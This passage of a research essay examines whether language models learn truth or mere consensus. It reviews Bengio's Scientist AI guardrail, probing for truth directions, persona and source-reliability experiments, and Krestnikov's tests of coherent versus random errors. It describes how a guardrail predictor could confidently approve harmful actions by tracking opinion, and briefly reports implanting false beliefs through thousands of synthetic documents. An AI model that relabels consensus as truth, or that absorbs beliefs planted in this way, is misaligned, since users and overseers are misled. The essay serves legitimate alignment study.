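The other place is the network's approximation of this posterior. Even if the ideal posterior favors truth, the network may learn the consensus because it is easier to find. Thousands of records show directly what people say about the wall, but finding the right answer requires combining several measurements. The parity experiments showed that gradient descent can miss a rule even though its description is very short.

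The two failures need different remedies. If the posterior favors truth but the network has learned consensus, more computation or a better training method could help. If the posterior itself favors consensus, more computation makes the problem worse. The training objective has its unique minimum at the posterior, so a network that had learned the truth would have a higher loss, and further training would push it towards consensus. In that case, only different data or a different prior could help.

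Bengio and colleagues plan to train a network from scratch rather than start from an existing language model, which already has features for what people tend to say. This should keep consensus from having an advantage at the start of training. But they suggest experiments with a retrained language model could provide early evidence for the design. If that model treated consensus as truth, a network trained from scratch might still not do so.

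### Is it enough to trust confident answers?

In his talk, Bengio said that the design does not fully solve ELK but gives enough for safety. He treats the predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". It trains on statements whose truth is certain, and he expects most of what it can be certain about to follow from them by deduction. He argued that its confident answers will be right with enough data and computation, although it may output "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer. In the worst case, it will output only what people would say can be deduced. A guardrail can still work in that case, because it can block any action that the predictor isn't confident is safe.

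Future harm is rarely certain, so Bengio would ask about its probability instead. The ideal posterior either gives a harm a probability between 0.9 and 0.95 or it doesn't, and a powerful enough predictor could deduce which.

This argument is reasonable if the network reads a truth variable. If the network relabels consensus instead, the argument still works fairly well for mathematics, where people seldom claim to have proved something false, so the network's errors would mostly be omissions of undiscovered theorems. But people often make false claims about the world with great confidence, and a relabelling network would repeat these just as confidently. Asking for a probability doesn't solve this, because the network could report a perfect posterior probability for a variable that represents what people think about the harm.

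Bengio and colleagues argue that if the meaning of a variable is unclear, the predictor should remain uncertain about it, which would make the guardrail more cautious. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a guardrail blocks any action with a risk above 1%. The risk that a new food additive causes serious harm is 0.1% if "harm" means what people would call harmful, and 30% if "harm" means actual harm. Even if the predictor gives the second meaning only a 10% probability, it would estimate the total risk at about 3.1%, so the guardrail would block the additive.

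This defence works only if the predictor gives both meanings a non-negligible probability. With a prior that halves a model's probability for each extra bit, odds of 90 to 10 correspond to a difference of only about 3 bits in total description length. If the consensus meaning is 20 bits shorter, the other meaning gets a probability of about one in a million, and the estimated risk stays close to 0.1%.

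The paper's separate safety argument relies on dangerous predictors being rare. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 critical messages, while a guardrail wrongly approves every one. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say the number is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. This caveat matters for relabelling, because one simple rule could produce all the errors at once if people generally thought such messages were harmless. The theorem also measures danger against the ideal posterior, so if the posterior itself confused harm with opinions about harm, a predictor that made the same mistake would not count as dangerous.

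Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved ELK, because the network might contain knowledge that it can't express in words. A network that has learned only consensus contains no such knowledge, so even a complete solution to ELK would not correct its answers.

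## Why would a network trained on text learn a truth feature at all?

Bengio and colleagues plan to make Scientist AI treat the truth of each claim as a possible cause of what people say. Nobody builds this into ordinary language models, but several research groups have found that true and false statements produce different activity inside these models, and that a simple classifier can often tell them apart.

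Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They call this the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax, for example, is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat. A network that tracks whether a passage is truthful can therefore predict the rest of it better.

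In the example with ten sources, a hidden bit for each claim saved space because it helped predict what many sources said about that claim. Here the hidden bit belongs to a passage and helps predict many claims in that passage.

### How much is it worth to know that a passage is truthful?

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the idea on artificial sequences of four tokens,

x  y  x′  y′,

where x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and y and y′ are answers. Each subject x has one correct answer, g(x). With probability ρ an example is true, and both answers are correct. Otherwise it is false, and both answers come at random from a list of |A| possible ones. Write T = 1 for a true example and T = 0 for a false one. The network never sees T, but once it knows the facts it can infer T almost perfectly. If y is the wrong answer to x, the example must be false, so y′ will be random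 too.

Now take a network that has memorised every correct answer and has to predict y′. If it ignores T, the best probability it can give to the correct answer is

P(y′ = g(x′)) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|,

which leaves (1 − ρ)/|A| for each wrong answer. When there are many possible answers, its average loss is close to

H₂(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ |A|,

where H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ). This quantity is the *binary entropy*, the average number of bits needed to specify whether an example is true. A network that uses T has no loss on true examples, because it knows the answer. On false examples it can only guess, at a cost of log₂ |A| bits. Its average loss is therefore

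(1 − ρ) log₂ |A|,

and using T saves about H₂(ρ) bits per example.

Suppose that 80% of the examples are true and that there are 1,000 possible answers. The network that ignores T has an average loss of 2.71 bits, and the one that uses it has a loss of 1.99, so T saves 0.72 bits per example. If the truth feature took 1,000 bits to describe, the total savings would exceed that after about 1,400 examples. With 99% true examples, T saves only 0.08 bits per example, so it would take about 12,400 examples.

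### Comparing the text with a stored answer

Ravfogel and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer to see how a network might compute T. The transformer averages the information from the tokens it has read. After training, when it reads "the capital of France", it adds its stored answer, Paris, to its internal vector and subtracts a marker for France. When it reads the answer "Paris", it adds the marker for France and subtracts Paris, so the contributions largely cancel. If the text says "Rome" instead, the vector is left with Paris and a marker for Italy on the positive side, and Rome and the marker for France on the negative side.

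These leftovers reveal the mismatch, but they differ for every pair, so no single direction in the network's activity can separate true from false at this stage. Because the contributions add up, the vectors for France–Paris and Italy–Rome have the same sum as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris. Any weighted sum of the entries therefore gives the two true pairs the same total score as the two false ones, so it can't put both true pairs above a threshold and both false ones below it.

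The transformer then applies a *normalization* layer, which rescales the internal vector to a standard length. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that everything except the leftovers has a squared length of 2, and that a false pair leaves four entries of size 1 while a true pair leaves none. The vector's length is then √2 ≈ 1.41 after a true pair and √6 ≈ 2.45 after a false one. Dividing by that length turns an entry that was 1 in both cases into 0.71 after the true pair and 0.41 after the false one. A threshold of 0.55 on that entry now separates true from false, whatever the subject.

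The same rescaling improves the predictions. After a true pair, the stored answer to the next question keeps a large score, so the network predicts it confidently. After a false pair, the scores shrink, so the network spreads its probability more widely. The truth signal therefore comes from stored facts and a standard layer, both of which the network already has.

In this simplified network, the signal appears even when every training example is true, although H₂(1) = 0 and the network gains nothing from it. The signal can therefore be a by-product of how the network stores facts. But when Ravfogel and colleagues also let the network learn its attention, again using only true examples, it attended only to the current subject, ignored the previous pair, and did not form the signal. A network that can learn to ignore the previous pair may need some false text in its training data before the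 comparison with that pair becomes useful.

### Facts first, truth later

In the main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parameters of a one-layer transformer on 512 subjects and 512 answers, with 99% true examples. Within about 1,000 batches, the network had learned the facts and correctly predicted over 99% of the answers in true examples. It was just as confident of the correct answer in false examples, where the actual answer was random. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network became less confident after a false first pair. A higher share of true examples delayed the signal, as one would expect from the smaller benefit, but it still emerged when 99.9% of examples were true.

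So the assertion-level solution, which records what usually follows each subject, came before the truth feature. Simplicity bias would suggest this order, but the experiment is weak evidence for the bias because two other things favour the same order. The network can't compare the text with a stored answer until it has stored one. Learning the facts also cuts the loss far more, from 9 bits per answer to about 0.17, a reduction more than 100 times as large as the 0.08 bits from knowing T. A network that stopped training between the two points would have stored all the usual answers but have no feature marking when a passage departs from them.

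The same order appeared when Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on simple factual sentences in English, pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false. It was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, a language model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. Ravfogel and colleagues gave each copy several statements, either all true or all false, followed by a factual sentence to complete. They also trained a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether the statements were true or false.

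| Training step | Correct completions | Classifier score (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Here the truth signal began to grow long before the model had finished learning facts, perhaps because its training text kept introducing new ones. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalization created the signal in Pythia, where it emerged gradually over many layers. Their small network shows one way a truth signal can arise, but it may well arise another way in large models.

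A model can also gain the ability to tell what is true from what sounds true, then lose it later in training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of the open model OLMo 3 saved at different points in its training. They showed each copy obvious claims with their correct labels, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan" (false). A model could match these labels using either of two rules, whether a claim is true or whether it sounds true. They then tested each copy on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. The two rules give different answers on these claims. Instead of improving steadily, the model repeatedly switched between the rules as training went on, even while its prediction loss looked stable.

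Wen and colleagues conjecture that shallow patterns learned early in training keep competing with more general ones for the network's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which ones win. They have some support from an arithmetic task, where selecting the training data let them keep a model either copying a pattern in the prompt or doing the sums.

### Do falsehoods cluster in real text?

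In the artificial data, the truth of one claim perfectly predicts the truth of the next. To test whether real text has any such pattern, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled the events. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false with probability 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

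The correlation is real but small. Finding one false event in an article raises the probability that another is false from about 2% to about 4%. From these figures, I roughly calculate that knowing one event's label reduces uncertainty about another's by only about 0.0003 bits. If the labels always matched, as in the artificial data, the reduction would be about 0.15 bits. Clues could add up over a long article, and language models train on a great deal of text, so even a tiny reduction might be enough for them to learn a truth feature. Falsehoods may also cluster less in news articles than on the web as a whole, which includes entire sites devoted to conspiracy theories.

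Another problem is that labels of this kind record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether the article is accurate. If an article correctly reports that the police did not arrest anyone, the arrest is labeled a false event. The clustering may therefore partly reflect how many denials the articles contain rather than how many falsehoods.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether a large model behaves as though falsehoods cluster. They gave Llama 3 8B simple sentences about which languages people speak and measured the probability it assigned to the correct last word. That probability was about 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. The model had evidently learned to predict more errors after errors. But all the sentences were of the same type, so it may have detected only that this text was wrong about languages, without representing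 truth in general.

When the researchers pushed the model's internal activity in the direction that separates true from false statements, the correct answer usually became more likely, even after false sentences. This suggests that the model's answers partly depend on that direction, at least for this kind of fact. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cautions that a model's most general truth directions may not affect whether its output is truthful.

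### The true answer or the usual one?

The main limit of these results is the definition of "truth" in the artificial data. Ravfogel and colleagues state that they define it as the answer that is frequent in training for a given subject. The correct answer to each question was also by far the most common one, and frequency was the only information the network could use to identify it.

Suppose most passages about the Great Wall say it is visible from the Moon. The network would store "visible" as the answer. If an astronaut wrote that nobody can see the wall from there, the network would classify the passage as unreliable because it contradicts the stored answer. It would then assign lower probabilities to its stored answers for the rest of the astronaut's text, although most of those answers are probably right.

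The calculation of the saving doesn't change if we replace "true" with "usual" throughout, so the experiments show that a network can learn a variable for whether a passage agrees with the majority. Such a variable would separate most true statements from most false ones, because the majority is usually right. It would fail on popular errors, so a model could have a clear "truth direction" and still show collapse in the representation. Popular errors can also follow a rule that a network could learn, unlike the random false answers in these experiments.

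### Truthfulness as a type of speaker

A network might do better than the majority by learning what kinds of people write text. Astronomers agree with everyone else about most things but disagree about the wall. If a network groups them with other careful writers, it can learn that this group, even if small, denies the popular claim.

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suppose that sources that tend to be truthful share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The network learns to recognise this type of speaker, which they call a *persona*. It can then infer the persona from a piece of text and continue in the same manner, even on topics where it has never seen that source.

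Their evidence from a large model comes from Alpaca, an early language model trained to follow instructions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A classifier given only Alpaca's internal activity while it processed a question could predict, somewhat better than chance, whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives, was about 65%. Alpaca had not yet started its answer, so the wording of the question must have carried a clue to the type of speaker.

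They then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others. The questions covered unrelated facts, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality could not help with a question about climate. Yet the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions can't explain the rise.

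A simpler explanation may account for part of this result. Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and that "no" is often the right answer. A model could therefore improve its score by learning to contradict the question. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although untruthful training cut it to 31%.

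To study the role of the training data directly, Joshi and colleagues built a small world of arithmetic. Each operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they picked one at random to count as true. In one version, some speakers nearly always used the true meanings and another nearly always used the false ones. They trained transformers on these speakers' equations, along with equations from new speakers who used only three of the four operators. The transformers then had to predict how the new speakers would use the fourth. They predicted that each new speaker would be as truthful or untruthful with it as with the other three.

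In the other version, each established speaker was truthful about a different set of operators, so no group was truthful in general. The networks no longer showed this pattern. They even predicted that the most truthful new speaker would give false answers on the fourth operator, because the most similar established speaker did. The networks learned a general type of truthful speaker only when the same speakers were truthful about many things.

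The networks in the first version seemed to compute both answers before selecting one. A classifier could recover the true answer from their internal activity at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whichever type of speaker came first. The same method recovered the answer to an unrelated operation less than half the time. If large models work like this, collapse in the answer would be easy to produce, because a model could compute the true answer and still select the false one. It should also be relatively easy to correct, because training would only have to change the selection.

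However, the equations show only that there are two groups of speakers, not which group is right, as with the hidden bit in the example with ten sources. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field believe. A truthful persona in this sense could therefore be more accurate than popular opinion and still repeat the errors that experts share.

### Learning which sources to trust

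The persona account concerns how a network predicts different speakers. To build its own model of the facts, the network should also learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this happens.

They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and trained Pythia-2.8B on questions and answers about them. The training text also contained definitions that revealed who each string stood for. Every definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen.

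In a second stage, the model saw definitions of new strings with the same two tags, but no questions about them. It later answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so the first stage must have changed how it learned from new text. The effect was stronger in larger models, and it also appeared in small networks with no previous training on language.

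Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure of the cause. The first stage may leave the network in a state where learning a reliable definition improves its answers more than learning an unreliable one does. Their measurements of the training updates are consistent with this. In the standard version of the experiment, they could not tell from the model's internal activity which tag a string's definition had carried, so the model probably doesn't look up the source when it answers. It may instead learn less from the unreliable source and keep no record of where a belief came from.

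Two further results make "trust" a doubtful description. When the researchers made each tag match its definitions' reliability only 95% of the time, the model relied on the tag more than on whether a definition fitted the answers, absorbing wrong definitions with the reliable tag better than correct ones with the unreliable tag. When they asked the model directly for the name behind a string, definitions with a new tag worked even better than those with the reliable tag. The model may have learned to discount one source rather than to believe the other, though the new tag's advantage disappeared when both stages ran together. All these results come from artificial text, and it is unknown whether ordinary training has the same effect.

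Reliability in this experiment means agreement with the rest of the training data. This can lead a model to favour one style of text over another. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on two conflicting biographies of each of 1,000 invented people, written in different styles. The model favoured the newspaper-style version over the novel-style version 63.9% of the time, and over the social-media-style version 60.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. This looks like good judgement, since newspapers are generally more accurate.

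But Li and colleagues created the same kind of preference for made-up newspapers. They added plain biographies that agreed with one newspaper more often than with another. The model came to prefer the newspaper with more support, even on people about whom the plain biographies gave no evidence. When both had equal support, it had almost no preference. All the facts were invented, so neither newspaper was more truthful. Anyone who can add enough agreeing text to the training data could make a source look reliable.

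Trained models do not necessarily use what they have learned about sources. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers. They told each model that a news site gave a particular number, and measured how much the model changed its answer. The 132 sites were real and varied in reliability and popularity. In nearly 670,000 trials, the models changed their answers about as much for unreliable sites as for reliable ones. A site's popularity affected the answers about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect.

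Newer and larger models were better at moving towards correct numbers, but no better at distinguishing the sources. The newest model in the test was GPT-5, from August 2025, so later ones may differ. In the test, reliable sites were also no more likely than unreliable ones to give the right number, so a model could lose the ability to distinguish sources without giving more wrong answers. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that simple instructions, such as to rate the source before answering, improved some aspects of a model's judgement. At least some of the models apparently had information about reliability that they didn't use until someone asked for it.

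## Do networks filter out falsehoods that follow a rule?

Popular errors often follow a pattern, unlike the random wrong answers in Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial data. A *coherent error* is a falsehood produced by one consistent rule, so a model can predict it. A *random error* follows no such rule.

By the logic of the two-part code, this difference could decide whether a network favours the truth. A network trained on both right and wrong answers has to encode both. Each random error takes extra bits, but the network has to store a false rule only once. Krestnikov tested this idea in a preprint posted in March 2026, which is so far the most direct test of whether compression favours truth. He has since revised the preprint and withdrawn several of its original conclusions.

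### Two answers to every problem

Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch, so they could not have learned the right answers from earlier text. The training text consisted of 5,000 maths problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one, in the same format and with nothing to show which was which.

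One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. In the random condition, the wrong solution contains a plausible slip and might end in 2x + 11. In the coherent condition, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type contain the same mistake. One false rule is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, so a(b + c) becomes ab + c instead of ab + ac, and the answer becomes 2x + 5. A network that has learned this rule can work out the wrong answer to a problem it has never seen.

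Correct and incorrect solutions are equally common in the training text, so a network that reproduces their frequencies assigns the correct solution a probability of one half. That probability also minimizes the loss. The network is filtering out falsehoods only if it assigns the correct solution a probability above one half.

### Why comparing pairs misleads

Researchers usually test for such a preference by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer and counting how often the model finds the correct one more probable. This is fair if only one wrong answer is possible. If there are N, and the network can't tell which one will appear, it has to divide half of the probability among them, so each gets 0.5/N. The correct answer then beats any single wrong answer, although the network has no preference for the truth:

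| Possible wrong answers | Probability of each | Correct answer's share against one of them | Correct answer's share against all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 91% | 50% |

Krestnikov therefore compares the correct answer with every wrong answer that his error-generating program could have produced for the same problem:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrong_N)].

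In the main experiment with random errors, each problem had an average of 12 possible wrong solutions. A network that reproduces the training frequencies has a share of exactly 50% for any N.

### A small preference against random errors

With random errors, transformers with 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution 59.0% of the probability. The preference looks much stronger in the pairwise test, where the same networks assigned the correct solution the higher probability in 87.4% of pairs. On a second set of problems, in which right and wrong solutions did not come in pairs, the correct solutions' share of the probability was 59.4%.

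With coherent errors, the correct solution's share was only 48.8%. The false solutions were slightly shorter on average, which makes them more probable because the network has fewer symbols to predict. When both solutions had the same length, the share was 49.3%, so the networks treated the false and true rules as practically equal.

The training objective doesn't reward even the preference against random errors. A share of 59% instead of 50% raises the average loss by at least 0.024 bits per solution, so a network that fitted the data perfectly would have no preference. The 59% must come from how the networks learn, and the increase in loss is so small that training only weakly discourages it.

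Smaller networks had lower shares on the main problems, down to 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters. This doesn't show that they preferred falsehoods, because networks of this size were bad at maths even without false training data. When Krestnikov trained them on a related set of problems with only correct solutions, they still gave about 36% of the probability to wrong answers, compared with 0.3% for networks with 86 million parameters.

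He also trained larger networks, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on new problems. The correct solution's share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against coherent ones. Making the networks about seven times larger did not help them filter out the false rule, but each network saw less than half of its training text, so longer training could change the result.

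### Rare truths and common rules

Networks can still favor correct solutions when random errors outnumber them. When every problem came with one correct solution and four different wrong ones, a network that simply reproduced those frequencies would have given the correct solution 20% of the time. Networks with 86 million parameters gave it 36.1% of the time.

Coherent errors are more dangerous when they are common. In networks with 3.5 million parameters, Krestnikov varied how much of the training text followed the false rule:

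| Correct text / false text | Pairs in which the network preferred the false answer |
|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 53% |
| 40% / 60% | 72% |
| 30% / 70% | 85% |
| 20% / 80% | 90% |

The pairwise test is fair here because the false rule allows only one wrong answer to each problem. The figures show only that the networks followed the majority, with some noise. The 72% doesn't show that they overestimated how common the false rule was, since a network that gave the false answer a probability of exactly 60% on every problem would rate it as more likely in every pair.

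Whether the majority is right therefore matters a great deal when a model gives its most probable answer. Developers control how often it does so with a *temperature* setting. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each answer with the probability it assigned to that answer, while near zero it almost always picks the most probable one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that temperature can greatly affect how well a model plays chess. They trained a transformer on games by players rated no higher than 1000. Playing against a chess program at a temperature near zero, it reached a rating of about 1500.

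Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. Weak players make different blunders, so the most common move in a position can be better than the move a typical player would make. They prove that if all players are equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a network that learns their moves perfectly can't outperform the best of them at a temperature of 1. A network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did, even at low temperature. The researchers attribute this to a lack of diversity in the games.

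In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on facts. They invented a world of people and places and simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. The experts' errors were independent of one another. A small language model trained on the experts' texts got over 80% of the facts right when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, it was right only about as often as a single expert.

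The model had not raised the probability of true answers much above their frequency in the text. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the true answer while the other 80 disagreed with one another, so the true answer was still the most common. The same splitting among wrong answers makes the pairwise test misleading, but here it helps the user. If the 80 had shared one misconception, the most probable answer would have been false, even though just as many experts knew the truth.

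A model can sometimes overcome shared misconceptions if people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues give a condition for two experts, a and b. Let r be the probability that an expert answers a question correctly, and g the probability that a text on the question comes from that expert. For the model to do better than both experts at a temperature of 1, the average over all questions must satisfy

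average of (r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b) > 0.

Suppose an astronomer is right 90% of the time and a travel writer 40%, both on telescopes and on the Great Wall. The astronomer writes 90% of the texts about telescopes, so the product for that topic is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The travel writer writes 90% of the texts about the wall, so the product there is −0.4. If the questions are split evenly between the two topics, the average is zero and the condition fails. Expertise can therefore protect a model on specialist topics, but not on topics where the least knowledgeable people write most of the texts.

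### When the problem reveals which error will come

Unlike random errors, a single false rule allows only one wrong answer to each problem, and the network can predict that answer. To separate the effects of these two differences, Krestnikov kept the list of possible wrong answers the same and changed only the method of choosing among them for the training text.

In these experiments, each wrong answer was a correct product plus an offset. In the easiest version to learn, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten fixed offsets was added. For example, if the offset for 7 was 3, the wrong product was 3 too large whenever that number ended in 7. A harder version used the last digit of the sum of two or three such digits. The networks never learned another version, which used a calculation on all the numbers in the problem.

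| How the training text selects the wrong answer | Correct answer's share at 474 million parameters |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a calculation the network never learns | 54.8% |
| By three digits | 48.8% |
| By two digits | 49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.4% |

The correct answer lost its advantage when the network could learn which error to expect. Larger networks of up to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results, with shares between 43.1% and 43.8% in the one-digit version.

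The correct answer was still more likely than the selected wrong answer, with about 65% of the probability in a direct comparison between the two. The network also gave some probability to other wrong answers. The averages imply that the correct answer had about 43% of the total, the selected wrong answer about 24% and all the others about 33%. The network had learned to favour one error but still couldn't predict it reliably.

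Krestnikov can't tell whether the share fell below 50% because the networks moved towards the false system or because they became less certain of the correct calculation. He had deleted the networks and stored only the ratios between the probabilities. The random and one-digit versions also used different problems, which may not have been equally hard. The result is therefore better evidence that a learnable error removes the truth's advantage than that it gives the falsehood an advantage.

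### The exception and the withdrawn claims

Networks did favor the correct answer over one simple false rule, which added the same constant to the first product in every problem and left the rest of the calculation correct. A network could in principle predict this error perfectly, yet the correct answer had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. The correct and false solutions were nearly the same length, so length can't explain the difference.

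Simplicity can't fully explain why the network preferred the correct answer. The wrong answer does take an extra step, because the network must first find the right product and then add something. But in another experiment, the false rules also added a step to the correct calculation, making every sum one too large and every difference two too small. There, the smallest networks preferred the correct answer in only 49.0% of pairs. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a false rule decide whether a network filters it out.

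The exception was part of a larger experiment on description length. The false rule stored a table of constants, and the first number in the product determined which one to add. A table with 64 constants takes more bits to describe than a table with one. If networks favoured the truth in proportion to how much shorter it was, its share should have risen with the size of the table. At 86 million parameters, it rose only when the comparison left out most of the wrong answers:

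| Constants in the false rule | Share against the wrong answer in the text | Share against all possible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 51.9% |
| 16 | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| 64 | 71.8% | 51.3% |

The networks had trouble learning the longer tables, so they spread their probability over several wrong answers. Each wrong answer became less probable, but the true answer did not become more probable overall.

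The same problem undermined the paper's original central argument. Krestnikov had trained networks on text in which the errors followed several simple rules, with a rule chosen at random for each problem. Networks preferred the correct answer in 47% of pairs when there was one false rule and in 79% when there were two. He had taken this as evidence that networks reject errors that need extra bits to specify which rule applies. But the correct answer's share of the probability was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two, so the second rule had only split the false answers' probability between them.

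He has therefore withdrawn the claim that the preference for truth grows with the description length of the false system. He has also withdrawn the claims that this preference exists at every model size and that networks actively favour coherent errors. The apparent preference for coherent errors was an effect of the shorter solutions. He still interprets the contrast between random and coherent errors in terms of compression, but no longer claims to have measured compression as the cause.

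This weakens the link between the two-part code and the answers networks learn to give. The earlier calculations suggest that a shorter description of the facts may help a network learn them, but saving bits does not by itself make the network assign more probability to true answers. The experiments suggest that this probability depends on whether the network can predict the errors.

### Can other facts expose a false rule?

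The strongest argument for a truth variable was that facts constrain one another. A false rule that works within one kind of problem might produce contradictions elsewhere, which could lead the network to filter it out.

Krestnikov found some signs of this. When he added to the problems checks that connected the false rules to other areas of maths, networks preferred the correct answer in 70.9% of pairs at 3.5 million parameters and 60.5% at 86 million, compared with about 47% and 51% without the checks. However, he measured this only by comparing pairs, so part of the increase may again come from splitting. In another test, adding correct problems from other areas until they made up 25% of the text raised the preference for correct derivatives from 35% to 56%, but the benefit shrank when he added more.

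The networks did not filter out the rules that made sums too large and differences too small, even though those rules contradicted each other. A network can learn one rule for addition and another for subtraction separately. The training text exposes a contradiction between them only if it contains something that depends on both.

Consistently rewriting a whole body of text also leaves few contradictions for a network to detect. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs using a fixed list, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". He then trained networks on equal amounts of original and altered text. The networks preferred the original paragraph in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, depending on their size. This comparison is less precise than the one for maths problems because the altered paragraphs were longer, but it showed no sign that the networks filtered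 out the altered version.

### Which of two conflicting documents does a model believe?

The maths problems contained no clues about who had written a solution. Real documents contain such clues, and several experiments show that models can use them. These experiments start with language models already trained on ordinary text, so the models have preferences and knowledge from that training.

*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a test with invented chatbots. Two news sources gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot did. For some of the chatbots, the training text also contained descriptions without a source, which agreed with one of the two news sources. When researchers asked about the other chatbots, the model's answers matched that source in every version of the test. The model had learned which source to follow from evidence about other chatbots, which the transformers trained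 on maths problems had no opportunity to do.

A document's wording can also be a clue to its reliability. When Li and colleagues added spelling mistakes to some of their invented biographies, the model preferred the correctly spelled version 59.5% of the time. Each biography had only one rival, so splitting can't have caused this. The preference for newspaper style also grew with model size in one model family they tested, and it persisted when they phrased the test statements like a novel. Careful spelling is a reasonable sign of reliability, but it would also favor a false rule in well-edited text.

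A source that is always wrong can still influence a model. In experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the model did slightly worse on new questions about strings with false definitions than about strings it had seen no definition for. The researchers suspect that the model had associated the words in each false definition simply because they appeared together.

Developers can make a model accept a falsehood that contradicts its earlier training if they train it on enough consistent documents, though its existing knowledge offers some resistance. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that this typically takes between 2,000 and 10,000 artificial documents of about 500 tokens each. By 10,000 documents, models largely accepted the more plausible false claims, while additional text kept increasing their acceptance of the more outrageous ones. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked about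 as well for the plausible claims but less well for the outrageous ones, which needed more variety.

Repetition can also override a model's preference for credible sources when the conflicting claims are in the prompt rather than the training text. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models favoured claims from governments and newspapers over those from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. These models were already trained, so the result doesn't show that repetition has the same effect during training.

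### From false algebra to human error

People's errors fall somewhere between random and coherent. Misremembered dates and typing mistakes tend to scatter, so the true answer can remain the most common even if many people are wrong. A shared myth gives everyone who believes it the same false answer. An ideology can also supply answers to new questions, so someone who knows a movement's positions on ten issues can often predict its position on the eleventh.

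Flattery resembles the experiment with the selected offsets. A flatterer tells different people different things, but the listener's opinion predicts the answer, much as the last digit did in that experiment. Myths, ideology and flattery all follow patterns, so a network may be able to learn them as easily as it learns the corresponding truths. Reducing its training loss would then do little to filter them out.

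This is an inference from arithmetic, and the evidence for it is limited. The experiments come from a single-author preprint, and the largest networks tested are far smaller than current commercial models, about which Krestnikov makes no claims. His exception also shows that networks sometimes favor the truth even when the falsehoods follow a rule. Most importantly, his data contain no information about speakers. In real text, a network could learn that travel writers follow one rule about the Great Wall and astronomers another, and predict what both groups write without treating the two rules as equally true.

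For the same reason, a share near 50% doesn't show that a network has no representation of the truth. The shares measure whether a network filters out a falsehood, not whether it represents the falsehood as false. A network could compute both the true answer and the false one, as networks seemed to do in the persona experiments, and divide its probability between them because the text doesn't indicate which will follow.

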